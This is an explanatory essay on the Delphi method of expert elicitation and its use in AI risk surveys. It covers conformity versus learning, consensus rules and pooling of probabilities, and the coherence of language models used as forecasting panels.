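The repeated anonymous rounds of the Delphi method can show an expert that other specialists disagree with her, and why. Survey software can't do this, though it can show her that two of her own answers conflict. The rounds may help experts correct their mistakes and learn from each other, but they may also lead experts to copy the majority.

### From bomb estimates to a standard procedure

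The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded in 1948 to advise the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, its first major study appeared in November 1951. RAND had asked seven experts by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States irreparably. One answered 167 and another 367.

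In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) writes that he and his colleague Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. They wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*). Dalkey guessed that by 1969 organisations had finished, started or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies, many of them forecasts of new technology for industry.

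Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic form of the method:

1. The organiser asks an open question, and the experts say which issues matter.
2. The organiser turns their replies into a questionnaire that asks for numbers.
3. The experts answer alone. The organiser calculates the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. The experts see this summary and answer again. Anyone still outside the middle half may have to give a reason, which the organiser passes on without a name.
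5. The organiser repeats step 4 until the answers settle, then takes the mean or median of the last round as the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) used four questionnaires. Most later studies skip the open-ended question and stop after two or three rounds.

Dalkey designed the procedure to avoid three problems with committees. The person who talks most has the most influence, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know, so Delphi participants answer anonymously. Much committee discussion is irrelevant to the question, so the organiser controls what feedback the group receives. Committees also push people to conform, so the organiser calculates the group's answer from everyone's final numbers without asking anyone to agree to it. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to change their minds, because they can do so without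 losing face.

### What the experiments found

In 1968, Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students had to estimate facts that the researchers could look up, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After they saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, their estimates moved much closer together. The group's median also became more accurate more often than not, but it improved much less than the narrowing might suggest. In one experiment with 20 questions, the median improved on eight, got worse on four and stayed the same on eight.

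Dalkey also compared the questionnaires with discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, took turns using each method. The questionnaire group was closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions and the discussion group on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, students who had already completed two Delphi rounds discussed the questions in groups of two or three and then answered again. The overall median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight, so the discussion did little to improve accuracy overall.

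*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments available at the time. Some compared Delphi groups with "statistical" groups, whose members have no contact and whose answers the researcher averages. Delphi did better in 12 of these studies, worse in two and equally well in two. If it had no advantage over simple averaging, it would win at least 12 of the 14 decided studies less than 1% of the time. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and the review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as having people estimate, talk, and estimate again.

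They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original in important ways. Most experiments used students and fed back only averages, while real panels consist of specialists who can explain their reasoning. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that studies often leave out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

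Delphi probably works better when participants know the subject. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, accuracy rose in their own fields and fell outside them. It makes sense for people who know little to move towards the group's median, but this doesn't help if everyone else was also guessing. This supports letting experts rate only the risks they know, as Saeri and colleagues did.

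### Learning or conforming?

RAND developed the Delphi method and also published a harsh critique of it. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and argued that researchers should replace it with rigorous questionnaires. In *Delphi Critique*, he also complained that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion" rather than the consensus it claimed to produce. On this view, when an expert sees that most people said 10%, she moves towards 10% because she doesn't like being the odd one out.

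Psychologists separate this "normative" influence from "informational" influence, which works through facts and arguments. To tell them apart, researchers need a control group that answers again without seeing any feedback. In the studies that had one, the feedback was either useless or harmful. But nearly all of those studies gave people only means or medians, which they could conform to, without any facts or arguments they could learn from.

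Rowe and Wright ran a better test in 1996. One group answered again without feedback, another saw averages, and a third saw the reasons behind other people's answers but no averages. The group that saw reasons changed its forecasts least but improved most in accuracy, because its changes tended to be in the right direction. The other two groups made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. So Sackman was probably right about feedback that consists only of averages. Rowe and Wright recommend sending the panel's mean or median together with everyone's reasons.

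In Dalkey's data, the group's median tended to be more accurate when students' independent first answers were close together. Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the feedback itself may have produced it. Even in the first round, the medians were further from the truth than random scatter around the right answer would explain. The students shared a bias, which averaging cannot remove.

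Evidence on how many rounds to run is mixed. In one study, accuracy improved until the fourth round, while in another it fell after the third. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds, and think it would be a mistake to add more to force agreement if experts have good reasons to differ.

### The IDEA protocol and SaferAI's panels

Some newer panels don't aim for consensus. For example, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure in which experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up ambiguous wording, bring out evidence and get people to question their assumptions. Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

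SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, then showed them five hacking puzzles in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts were to assume that it was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, with seven and a half to study it and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

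Only seven experts answered every question. Some interpreted a question differently from others, and the researchers dropped two people's answers after confirming in conversations after the workshop that they had misread it. The discussion was meant to catch such misreadings, but five minutes per puzzle apparently wasn't enough.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe a larger study of a ransomware attack on a small business. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters and then answered again. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. For example, an expert might give a step in the attack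 a 40% chance of success, with a plausible range of 25 to 60%, and be 80% confident in that range.

An expert's ranges show how firmly she holds her view, so Murray and colleagues could check whether people who disagreed with the group were less sure of themselves. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group and others hardly did. An expert with a low correlation may know something the others don't, or may have ignored the disagreement.

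Asking for four numbers per estimate also made the survey very long. The ransomware model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, each with five difficulty levels, so a round required 50 estimates, or 200 numbers. To save effort, the researchers skipped steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, though AI was supposed to help the attackers, and another gave identical figures for every difficulty level. Murray and colleagues don't mention anyone correcting either answer.

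SaferAI's panels estimate the parts of a risk rather than the probability of each level of harm, and a computer calculates the overall risk from those estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the computer simulates the attack many times to produce a distribution of expected annual damage. The resulting curve always satisfies the monotonicity constraint, even if an expert gives silly answers about the parts. But it describes uncertainty about the yearly average, so the chance of one terrible year could be higher or lower than the curve shows.

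### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a study closer to the original Delphi method, with no discussion. In September 2025, experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the results and could revise their ratings. The feedback was an AI-written summary followed by histograms of the group's answers and the experts' anonymous comments.

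In the published example of severity feedback, on AI that pursues its own goals, the "reasoning" category has only 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk. Rowe and Wright suggest collecting reasons from everyone, partly because people can arrive at the same number for different reasons. Showing readers a histogram of over a hundred people's answers with only a dozen people's reasons encourages conformity much more than learning. Busy experts may also have read only the AI summary, though in this example it gave both sides, including the argument that current AI systems have no goals of their own.

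Experts may have seen the group's severity answers only once, which would have given them a single chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe in response. The supplement describes its example of vulnerability feedback as coming from rounds 2 and 3, but its example of severity feedback as coming from round 3. The paper's description of the method makes no such distinction, so the difference could just be a matter of labelling.

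Pre-filling each round with people's earlier answers should have reduced drop-out and stopped people from changing numbers just because they had forgotten them. It probably also weakened the histogram's influence, since leaving the old answer alone was easiest. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell experts who reconsidered and kept their answers from those who just clicked "next".

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The paper presents its results as the full panel's, and the number of raters for each risk matches that, so the final figures apparently include some earlier answers from the 58 who left. Excluding those answers could have biased the results. If the 58 had given catastrophe ten points more than everyone else, on average, dropping them would have lowered the panel's mean by about two points.

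### A consensus rule that didn't cover severity

Experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. In the paper, these ratings reach consensus when at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are on the median itself. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, so a rating with 55% of answers on the median could be consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the paper's. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

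The second condition is easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, more than half the experts must have answered 5, which automatically satisfies the 50% version. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. The first condition is easier to meet in the middle, since answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3, but only 4 and 5 are within a point of 5. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain some of that difference, depending on which version they applied.

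The researchers didn't apply the consensus rule to severity because each expert gave a whole probability distribution, not a single answer to compare with the median. They could have used each expert's mean severity score, but very different distributions can have the same mean, so the rule would have counted some large disagreements as consensus.

Measuring how far people moved would have been more useful. An expert's movement is the sum of the changes in her points for each level, ignoring minus signs, divided by two. If she goes from 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to 15, 25, 30, 20 and 10, the changes add up to 20, so she has moved 10 points. The paper doesn't report this or any other comparison of severity answers between rounds. The team has made its data public, so other researchers could calculate this movement if the files keep the rounds separate.

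Without those figures, the best evidence is the spread of the final answers, which had a standard deviation of about 27 points for dangerous capabilities. However much the answers changed between September and November, the panel was still far from agreement.

The effect of conformity on the published numbers would have depended on what people conformed to. Suppose the experts had started with a mean of 21.5% for catastrophe and a median of 7%. If each had moved a third of the way to the mean, the mean would have stayed the same, but its confidence interval would have become a third narrower, shrinking from 9.5 points to 6.3, for example. The result would have looked more certain though nobody had learned anything. If each had moved a third of the way to the median instead, the mean would have dropped to about 16.7%. People who look at a histogram probably move towards the tallest bars, which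 is more like the second case.

Saeri and colleagues showed everyone both the histograms and the comments, so the effect of the arguments couldn't be separated from the effect of seeing where the majority was, even with the full data. A future survey could separate them by showing a random half of the panel both the histograms and the comments, and the other half only the comments.

### The tournament in which few people changed their minds

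The 2022 tournament gave people months to debate, and the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive arguments. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Several participants later gave explanations on the Effective Altruism Forum. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for comments on it, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant found it hard to feel connected to a team of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and thought a team of three to five would have worked better. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, and doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics. A third mentioned drop-out and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

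These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that anonymity protects people from pressure while removing much of what makes an argument worthwhile. The IDEA protocol is a compromise in which experts make private estimates before and after a live discussion.

Dalkey's students converged when the forecasters didn't because the students had no strong views about African telephones and nothing to lose by changing their estimates. Rowe and Wright expect experts to resist changing their estimates unless they can see the value of the feedback, and the superforecasters and AI specialists arrived with views they had often defended before. Their lack of convergence is somewhat reassuring about conformity, since people who give in to social pressure would have changed their estimates over four months. But it also means that exchanging reasons, the part of Delphi with the best evidence behind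 it, did little to settle this disagreement.

### What another round can and can't fix

Rounds are good at exposing questions that experts have read in different ways. If some experts add up cybercrime losses over five years and others think of one enormous attack, the histogram may have two humps, and the comments should explain why. In the survey of 272 experts, one expert compared two others' comments and asked whether harm meant all harm or only the harm that AI adds. Another asked for a category for people whom a biased system refuses a loan or a job, though the survey's "affected stakeholder" already seems to include them.

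Someone then has to respond to such comments. Saeri and colleagues don't describe sending out any clarification between rounds, and changing the rubric halfway through would have made the rounds hard to compare. The classic method deals with this by starting with an open round in which the panel helps define the questions. Saeri and colleagues instead piloted the survey with six people, which takes less effort but is less likely to turn up every misreading.

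Group feedback doesn't tell an expert that her own answers conflict, and it can create a conflict. Suppose an expert gives severe harm or worse 40% and catastrophe 30%. She sees that the group's median for severe harm or worse is 20%, finds the arguments persuasive and lowers her answer to 25%. If she leaves catastrophe at 30%, her answers now break the monotonicity constraint. Moving every answer the same fraction of the way towards a monotone group curve would avoid this, but people who revise one page at a time won't do that. A survey that asks threshold by threshold should therefore check the answers again after each round. Rowe and Wright recommend using coherence checks in Delphi surveys where feasible, and asking for frequencies instead of probabilities or odds.

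Rounds also cannot test whether the group is right. Dalkey knew that his groups' answers converged much more than they improved because he could look up how many telephones there were. No organiser can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. After three rounds, an expert's number reflects more thought and more arguments, which has some value, but the panel has received no new information from outside.

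### Pooling the answers

After the last round, the organisers have a set of answers from each expert and need one set for the group. Dalkey gave a reason to pool the answers instead of choosing an expert at random. If the truth is higher than the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. If the truth is lower, the same applies to everyone who answered above the median, so in both cases the median is at least as close to the truth as half the panel.

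If every expert's exceedance probabilities are in order, the mean and the median are in order too. The mean stays in order because adding up larger numbers gives a larger total. For the median, suppose the third-highest answer for catastrophe is 8%. Then three experts gave catastrophe at least 8%, and they must have given severe harm or worse at least 8% too. The third-highest answer for severe harm or worse is therefore also at least 8%. The same argument works for every rank, including the middle.

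Category probabilities are different because their medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose one expert is certain that harm will be minor, another that it will be substantial and a third that it will be catastrophic. At least two of the three experts give 0% to each of the five levels, so every median is 0%, even though one of the levels must occur. The total can also exceed 100%. If three experts split their probability 50–50 between minor and substantial, minor and severe, and substantial and severe, the median is 50% for each of those levels, or 150% in all.

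The solution is to convert each expert's answers to exceedance probabilities first:

| | Minor or worse | Substantial or worse | Severe or worse | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of minor harm | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certain of substantial harm | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Certain of catastrophe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Median | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

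Both pooled rows are coherent, but they differ greatly. Subtracting along the row of means gives a one in three chance each of minor harm, substantial harm and catastrophe. Doing the same with the medians gives substantial harm a probability of 100%. The medians don't reflect the views of the expert who expects a catastrophe or the one who expects hardly any harm.

Rowe and Wright mention using the median, or a mean that excludes the most extreme answers, to protect against outliers. That makes sense when an extreme answer is probably a mistake. But in a survey about catastrophes, the extreme answers may contain most of the panel's information about the worst outcomes, so discarding them is a substantive choice. Saeri and colleagues used the mean, and SaferAI did too, in effect. Its simulation picks one of the nine experts at random each time and uses only that person's estimates, which gives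 the same curve as averaging the nine experts' curves.

Some researchers average the logarithms of the answers instead, which gives the geometric mean. Dalkey did this in some of his analyses because his students seemed to think in ratios. If three experts give catastrophe probabilities of 20%, 2% and 0.2%, the ordinary mean is 7.4% and the geometric mean is 2%. The geometric mean also keeps exceedance probabilities in order, but a single answer of 0% makes the group's figure 0%, whatever the others say.

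All of these guarantees assume that the same people answered every question. Suppose the experts answer as follows, and the third skips a question:

| | Severe or worse | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 8% |
| Second expert | 2% | 1% |
| Third expert | no answer | 40% |
| Mean | 6% | 16.3% |
| Median | 6% | 8% |

No expert has contradicted herself, but the group's probability of catastrophe is higher than its probability of severe harm or worse, whichever average the analyst uses. Leaving out the third expert would restore the order, but it would also remove the most worried person from the panel and cut the mean for catastrophe to 4.5%. A better solution is to apply the monotonicity constraint, under which the third expert's answer for severe harm or worse must be at least 40%, the figure she gave for catastrophe. Filling in 40% raises the group's mean for severe harm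 or worse to 17.3%, just above the 16.3% for catastrophe. The analyst should say that the pooled number is a minimum, because 40% is the lowest answer she could coherently have given.

Drop-out between rounds causes the same problem. Suppose four experts put the probability of catastrophe at 40%, 10%, 5% and 5% in the first round, for a mean of 15%. If the first expert then leaves and the others repeat their answers, the mean in the last round is 6.7%. Discussion seems to have made the panel less worried, though nobody has changed their mind. To see whether a Delphi survey changed opinions, an analyst has to compare the first and last answers of the people who gave both.

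## Consistency of language models used as forecasting panels

Long lists of thresholds tire experts, and researchers cannot reassemble a panel of 272 people to test whether one ambiguous word changed their answers. Language models avoid both problems. A researcher can ask a model about every combination of threshold and horizon, each in a new session with no record of its earlier answers, then change the wording and ask everything again. Models have also become good enough at short-run forecasting to make this worth trying. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test.

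### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, is a dashboard of weekly forecasts by four models. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute picks the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and allows only one per family. Each model does its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

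The headline figures are medians of the four models' answers. These are the ones from 10 September 2026, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity:

| Horizon | Caused by AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The medians are coherent in that they rise as the forecast horizon lengthens and that the median for AI never exceeds the median for all causes together. The institute also publishes each model's forecasts, so readers can look for contradictions that would not show in the medians.

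The institute's human experts gave lower figures a few months earlier, with 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves 2.2% for causes other than AI, compared with 2.5% for the models. The models' forecasts therefore seem to differ from the experts' on AI but hardly at all on nuclear war or pandemics, though subtracting medians is only a rough method.

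The panel had only four models, so one model's answer could change the median a lot. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest probability, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts averaged 6% and both lay between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. If GPT-6 Astra had also given 1.5%, the median would have dropped to between 3% and 3.75%.

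By October, AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was less than 5%, while its estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5% (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The AI estimate had dropped by a point in a few weeks, which could reflect real news, a change in the line-up of models, or different search results.

AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI-related incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. Harm can reach a threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. AIRO counts 100,000 deaths the same as $220 billion, or $2.2 million a death. In the rubric for the 272-expert survey, the dollar value of a death changed tenfold between severe and catastrophic harm. If AIRO uses the same value at every threshold, the death and dollar figures rise in proportion, and any harm that passes a higher threshold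 also passes the lower ones.

The models also forecast the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimate the risks if the score is above or below their own median forecast. These estimates can be checked for coherence. Each half has a 50% chance by definition, so a model's overall probability should be exactly halfway between its two conditional ones. For example, a model that gives 0.5% overall and 0.7% for the higher half should give 0.3% for the lower half. The institute has also reported that when each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

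Language models may be weaker on conditional questions, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that models from a year earlier did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed thought newer models were still behind the best superforecasters.

### A Delphi panel with no people in it

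Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models for every role in a Delphi study. Five panellists each had a persona, such as malware analyst or security compliance officer. Another model, the mediator, summarised the panel's numbers and arguments between rounds without naming anyone.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of such panels on three hacking benchmarks that list how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the rest and asked it to estimate the missing score. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave estimates that correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores missed by 12 to 20 points.

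Those correlations come from a single round, so they show how good the models' first guesses were, not what the Delphi procedure added. They also depended on the models recognising the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. A model that knows which AI systems are strong can rank another system against them, but there is no similar list of AI catastrophes to help it estimate the probability of harm.

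The comparisons with human panels used two rounds. In a rerun of SaferAI's malware pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5.0 points on average, while the human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The Opus 4.1 panel gave higher risk estimates and differed from the same human panel by 12.8 points. In a rerun of SaferAI's ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers.

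The models also did worse at long range. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' 120 mm. For 2300, the two model panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 are also long-range, and there is far less physics to base them on.

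The most useful result came from correcting a misread question. One ransomware question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five panellists in each model panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1 also started close, but rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level. When SaferAI's researchers found that two people in their pilot had misread a question, they could only discard the answers.

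The feedback rounds affected models roughly as Sackman feared they would affect people. In the ransomware rerun, feedback narrowed the gap between different personas on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the gap between the same persona on two different models only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Assigning a persona, such as compliance officer, changes little about the model, so near-unanimity among one model's personas is no sign of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models.

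### Do models contradict themselves?

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran early tests of the consistency of language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and several colleagues, later compared related forecasts, such as those for an event and its negation, and measured how much a bettor could gain from the contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that this and other work from the period found systematic incoherence.

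Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges. Some of these 14 events are nested, such as a return below zero and a return below one standard deviation, so a model could violate the monotonicity constraint as well as other rules.

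Their measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the smallest amount for which the answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most that amount. Answers of 10% for at least 100 deaths and 15% for at least 1,000 would score 0.025, because moving each by 2.5 percentage points, to 12.5%, makes them coherent.

The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At a score of 0.199, some answers in a typical set would have to move by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

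Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B alone:

- Asking about all 14 events in one session removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Asking about an event together with its opposite reduced it, but asking about less closely related pairs increased it.
- Adding a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased it.
- Averaging five repeated answers barely helped, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

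The last result means that the model consistently gave answers that contradicted each other, rather than slipping at random. The incoherence was three to four times as large for returns two to ten years ahead as for next-day returns. These experiments were about stock prices, with plenty of data in the prompt, so they can't show how incoherent the same model would be about AI catastrophes.

Training can reduce inconsistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make better forecasts and then ran the checks by Paleka and colleagues. The betting profits available from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15% overall and by 67% on "consequence" checks, which test the monotonicity constraint that an event can't be more probable than something it implies. Consistency between events and their negations got worse.

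Another approach is to penalise incoherence directly during training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a model trained this way, whose median inconsistency between statements and their negations fell from 0.282 to 0.0015. Part of the drop came from a second training signal that rewarded accurate probabilities, which on its own cut the figure to 0.118. Larger models also looked more coherent, but at least partly because their probabilities were more extreme. Extreme answers can be consistent without being accurate, as when a forecaster gives 0% for every threshold.

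### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use models as stand-ins for a whole population of respondents, and the response format matters even more for that use. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models up to 500 personas, each defined by four traits such as age and education, and asked them real survey questions that allowed several answers. In one format each persona picked its answers, and in the other it gave a probability for each possible answer.

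When the personas had to pick, some answers were never chosen. This happened in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and possible answer across the three main surveys. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. The probability format had no such gaps, and it came closer to the real results wherever people could choose as many answers as they liked.

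On a German question that allowed up to two answers, two models gave probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%, while the real respondents' choices added up to 192%. Scaling the probabilities down made them more accurate than the answers the models gave by picking options.

A risk survey that asked simulated experts to pick the most likely level of harm could go wrong in the same way. If every persona thought substantial harm was most likely but gave catastrophe a 10% chance, the survey would record a 0% chance of catastrophe.

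Doudkin also asked each model, without personas, what share of the population would choose each answer. This was more accurate than the picking format in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.3 points against 12.4. So reproducing a survey's totals with a simulated panel doesn't show that the panel's members behave like people.

A panel of many different language models may still give similar forecasts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written,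 including published polls. To the extent that they do, they aren't independent evidence about the risk.

Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 are probabilities of different events. Kauk's question has no end date and includes permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths. AIRO's includes the death of a tenth of humanity, from which the species could recover. Neither event includes the other, so either probability could be higher without inconsistency.

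### What a consistent forecast is worth

Anyone who runs a model panel can easily get consistent answers by asking all the questions in one session, telling the model that worse harm must never get a higher probability than lesser harm, or adjusting the answers afterwards with isotonic regression.

A language model's consistency is informative only if the model had a chance to be inconsistent. Asking related questions in separate sessions gives it that chance, as spacing them apart did for the students in Karvetski and colleagues' study. A sensible procedure would be to ask about each threshold in a separate session to measure incoherence, then ask about all of them together to get the forecast, and publish both results.

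Even then, the usual measure would miss the errors that matter most here. Suppose a model gives 0.01% to one category of catastrophe and 0.02% to a worse subset of it. The subset's probability should be lower, not double, but the guaranteed profit is only 0.00005 per dollar. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit that large by itself. For rare events, a test should compare the ratios of the probabilities instead.

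A separate difficulty is that nobody can score the forecasts. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will hardly distinguish AIRO's 0.47% from a forecast of 5%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then favour the lower one by about 51 to 49.

Harford suggests that smaller losses, which people can observe, might help in judging the larger risks. AIRO's thresholds start at around a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, so there will be some outcomes to check forecasts against at the lower ones. If the models badly underestimate those losses, there will be good reason to distrust their figures for catastrophe. Success would be less informative, because a forecaster can be right about common accidents and wrong about the tail. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models scored better under conventional scoring at a single threshold,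 but worse on the same forecasts when the scores included the upper tail. AIRO chooses its models by capability. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risks, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for an expensive one, so the selection rule may itself raise AIRO's estimates.

Top human and AI forecasters have also continued to underestimate AI progress since the 2022 tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Any forecast of an AI catastrophe includes a forecast of AI progress. The institute's experts said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the model just raises all its AI-related numbers without working out the consequences.

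The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated method. It doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the institute's expert panel. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models' forecasts, because their neat tables of thresholds and horizons, updated every week, can easily be mistaken for the results of a tested calculation.

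Despite this objection, researchers could use model panels to test a questionnaire before sending it to experts. They could give a severity rubric to several models, read the models' reasoning and look for questions that the models interpret differently. This does not require trusting the models' probabilities. The test would give some false alarms, since most of the model panellists misread the ransom question while the human median stayed close to the intended reading. It would probably also miss some wording that confuses only people.
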